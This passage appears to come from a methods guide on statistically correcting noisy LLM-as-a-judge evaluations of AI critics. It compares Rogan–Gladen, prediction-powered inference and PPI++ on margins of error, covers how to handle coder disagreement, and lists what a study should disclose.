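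*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that in large samples even the basic method has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen unless the judge is perfect. It also compares the methods on votes between pairs of chatbot answers, using 41 to 49 human votes for each pair of models. The 90% intervals for the share of votes won were 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++, 35 to 44 with the basic method and 76 to 96 with Rogan–Gladen. However, by the usual formula, the human votes alone would give an interval of about 25 points, so the judges in that test were too weak to add anything.

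### Assumptions and costs

The last column of this table shows the margin of error for the critic with 30 critiques, assuming 200 labelled issues, 500 unlabelled ones and no clustering by paper.

| Method | What has to be true | Human labels | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | false and missed matches cancel out | none | not meaningful, since the estimate is 12.6 points too high |
| Human labels only | the labelled issues are a random sample | for each critic | ±6.8 points |
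| Rogan–Gladen | the error rates are the same in the labelled and unlabelled issues | one set, if all critics have the same rates, otherwise for each critic | ±10.3 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | the labelled issues are a random sample | for each critic | ±7.2 points |
| PPI++ | the labelled issues are a random sample | for each critic | ±5.7 points |

In this example, Rogan–Gladen and basic prediction-powered inference both do worse than using the human labels alone. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* works out when this happens for Rogan–Gladen. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% before the correction can beat human labels alone, even at a true rate of 50%, where the correction helps most. None of the seven judges tested on chatbot comparisons was accurate enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

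One advantage of Rogan–Gladen is that the labelled set can contain a larger share of covered issues than the full data, as long as the error rates stay the same. The basic form of prediction-powered inference becomes biased in that case. But oversampling near misses also changes the error rates, because matchers make more errors on them, so either method then needs weights. Researchers who use earlier results to choose each new item to label need a further adjustment, because most versions of prediction-powered inference assume a sampling plan fixed in advance, as *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes.

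*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) cites a proof that correcting a judge's errors can at most halve the number of human labels needed when the judge is no more accurate than the systems it evaluates. This limit might not apply to a matcher, because comparing two critiques is easier than finding the flaw. Still, in a small study, it will often be best to have people label every issue instead of using a model.

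The correction is needed even when kappa is high. In one of Arawjo's simulations, tests that relied on a judge with a kappa of 0.81 wrongly found a difference between two equal systems about 37% of the time, when the intended rate was 5%.

### When competent people disagree

All these corrections take the human labels as the standard, so researchers need a way to handle disagreements between coders. Some disagreements come from slips, such as overlooking the name of a missing method, which the coders can fix after a short discussion. Others come from a gap in the match rule, in which case the researchers should change the rule and test it on new pairs. A third kind remains even with a good rule and careful coders because the critique itself is ambiguous. For example, a reviewer who wrote "too few baselines" may have meant either of two things.

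Forcing a single answer in those last cases hides real uncertainty. Suppose three people judge whether a critic covered each of 100 issues:

| Coders who say the issue is covered | Issues |
|---|---|
| all three | 30 |
| two | 10 |
| one | 10 |
| none | 50 |

Coverage is 40% by majority vote, 30% if all three coders must agree, and 50% if one is enough, so the coders disagree on a fifth of the issues. Researchers can preserve this disagreement by recording the share of coders who chose each label. An issue with two votes out of three then counts as two thirds of a covered issue. Prediction-powered inference can use these fractions because it only needs averages, while the Rogan–Gladen formula requires one correct answer for each issue.

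*Alignment under Hard Negative Re-Pairing* keeps both annotators' original labels and reports results separately for the captions on which they agreed. To calculate the judge's accuracy, however, the team had ChatGPT settle the annotators' 52 disagreements. ChatGPT was a poor choice because it may make the same mistakes as the model judge, and a third person would have been better.

Researchers can also report the main result under each coder's labels. Crayton did this with two model raters and did not force them to agree. One difference between prompts was 7.0 points under one rater's labels and 10.7 under the other's, so only its size depended on the rater.

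If people disagree because they define "the same issue" differently, the clearest solution is to publish results under two rules, such as exact matches only and exact plus partial matches. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* shows how much can depend on this choice. The study tested whether a model finds more errors in a text when it can also read the source document. With one matching method, access to the source raised the share of errors found from 65% to 91%. With another, the share was 95% without the source and 92% with it. The second method gave credit for quoting the right passage even if the complaint did not identify the error. A reader who saw only one of these results would misjudge how firmly the experiment supports it.

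### What a study should disclose

A study should answer the questions listed earlier about its coders, its sample and their agreement. Arawjo and Fiedler also offer checklists for studies that use model judges. Adapted to critique matching, and with a few additions, they call for these further details:

- the match rule, the full prompt, the exact model version, its settings and any cut-off
- how the pipeline split reviews and merged duplicates, with the number of critiques from each critic
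- the size of each group from which the researchers drew pairs or issues to label, and the weights
- how the coders settled their disagreements
- which data the researchers used to tune the prompt, and whether they changed anything after seeing the test results
- sensitivity and specificity for each critic, with a statement of whether they refer to pairs or issues
- both the raw and the corrected results, the correction method and the effective number of labels
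- what the confidence intervals include, such as the choice of papers, the limited number of labels and variation between runs
- results under a second match rule, or the distribution of the coders' labels, if people often disagreed
- the pairs, the original human labels and the model's verdicts, so that others can apply a different rule
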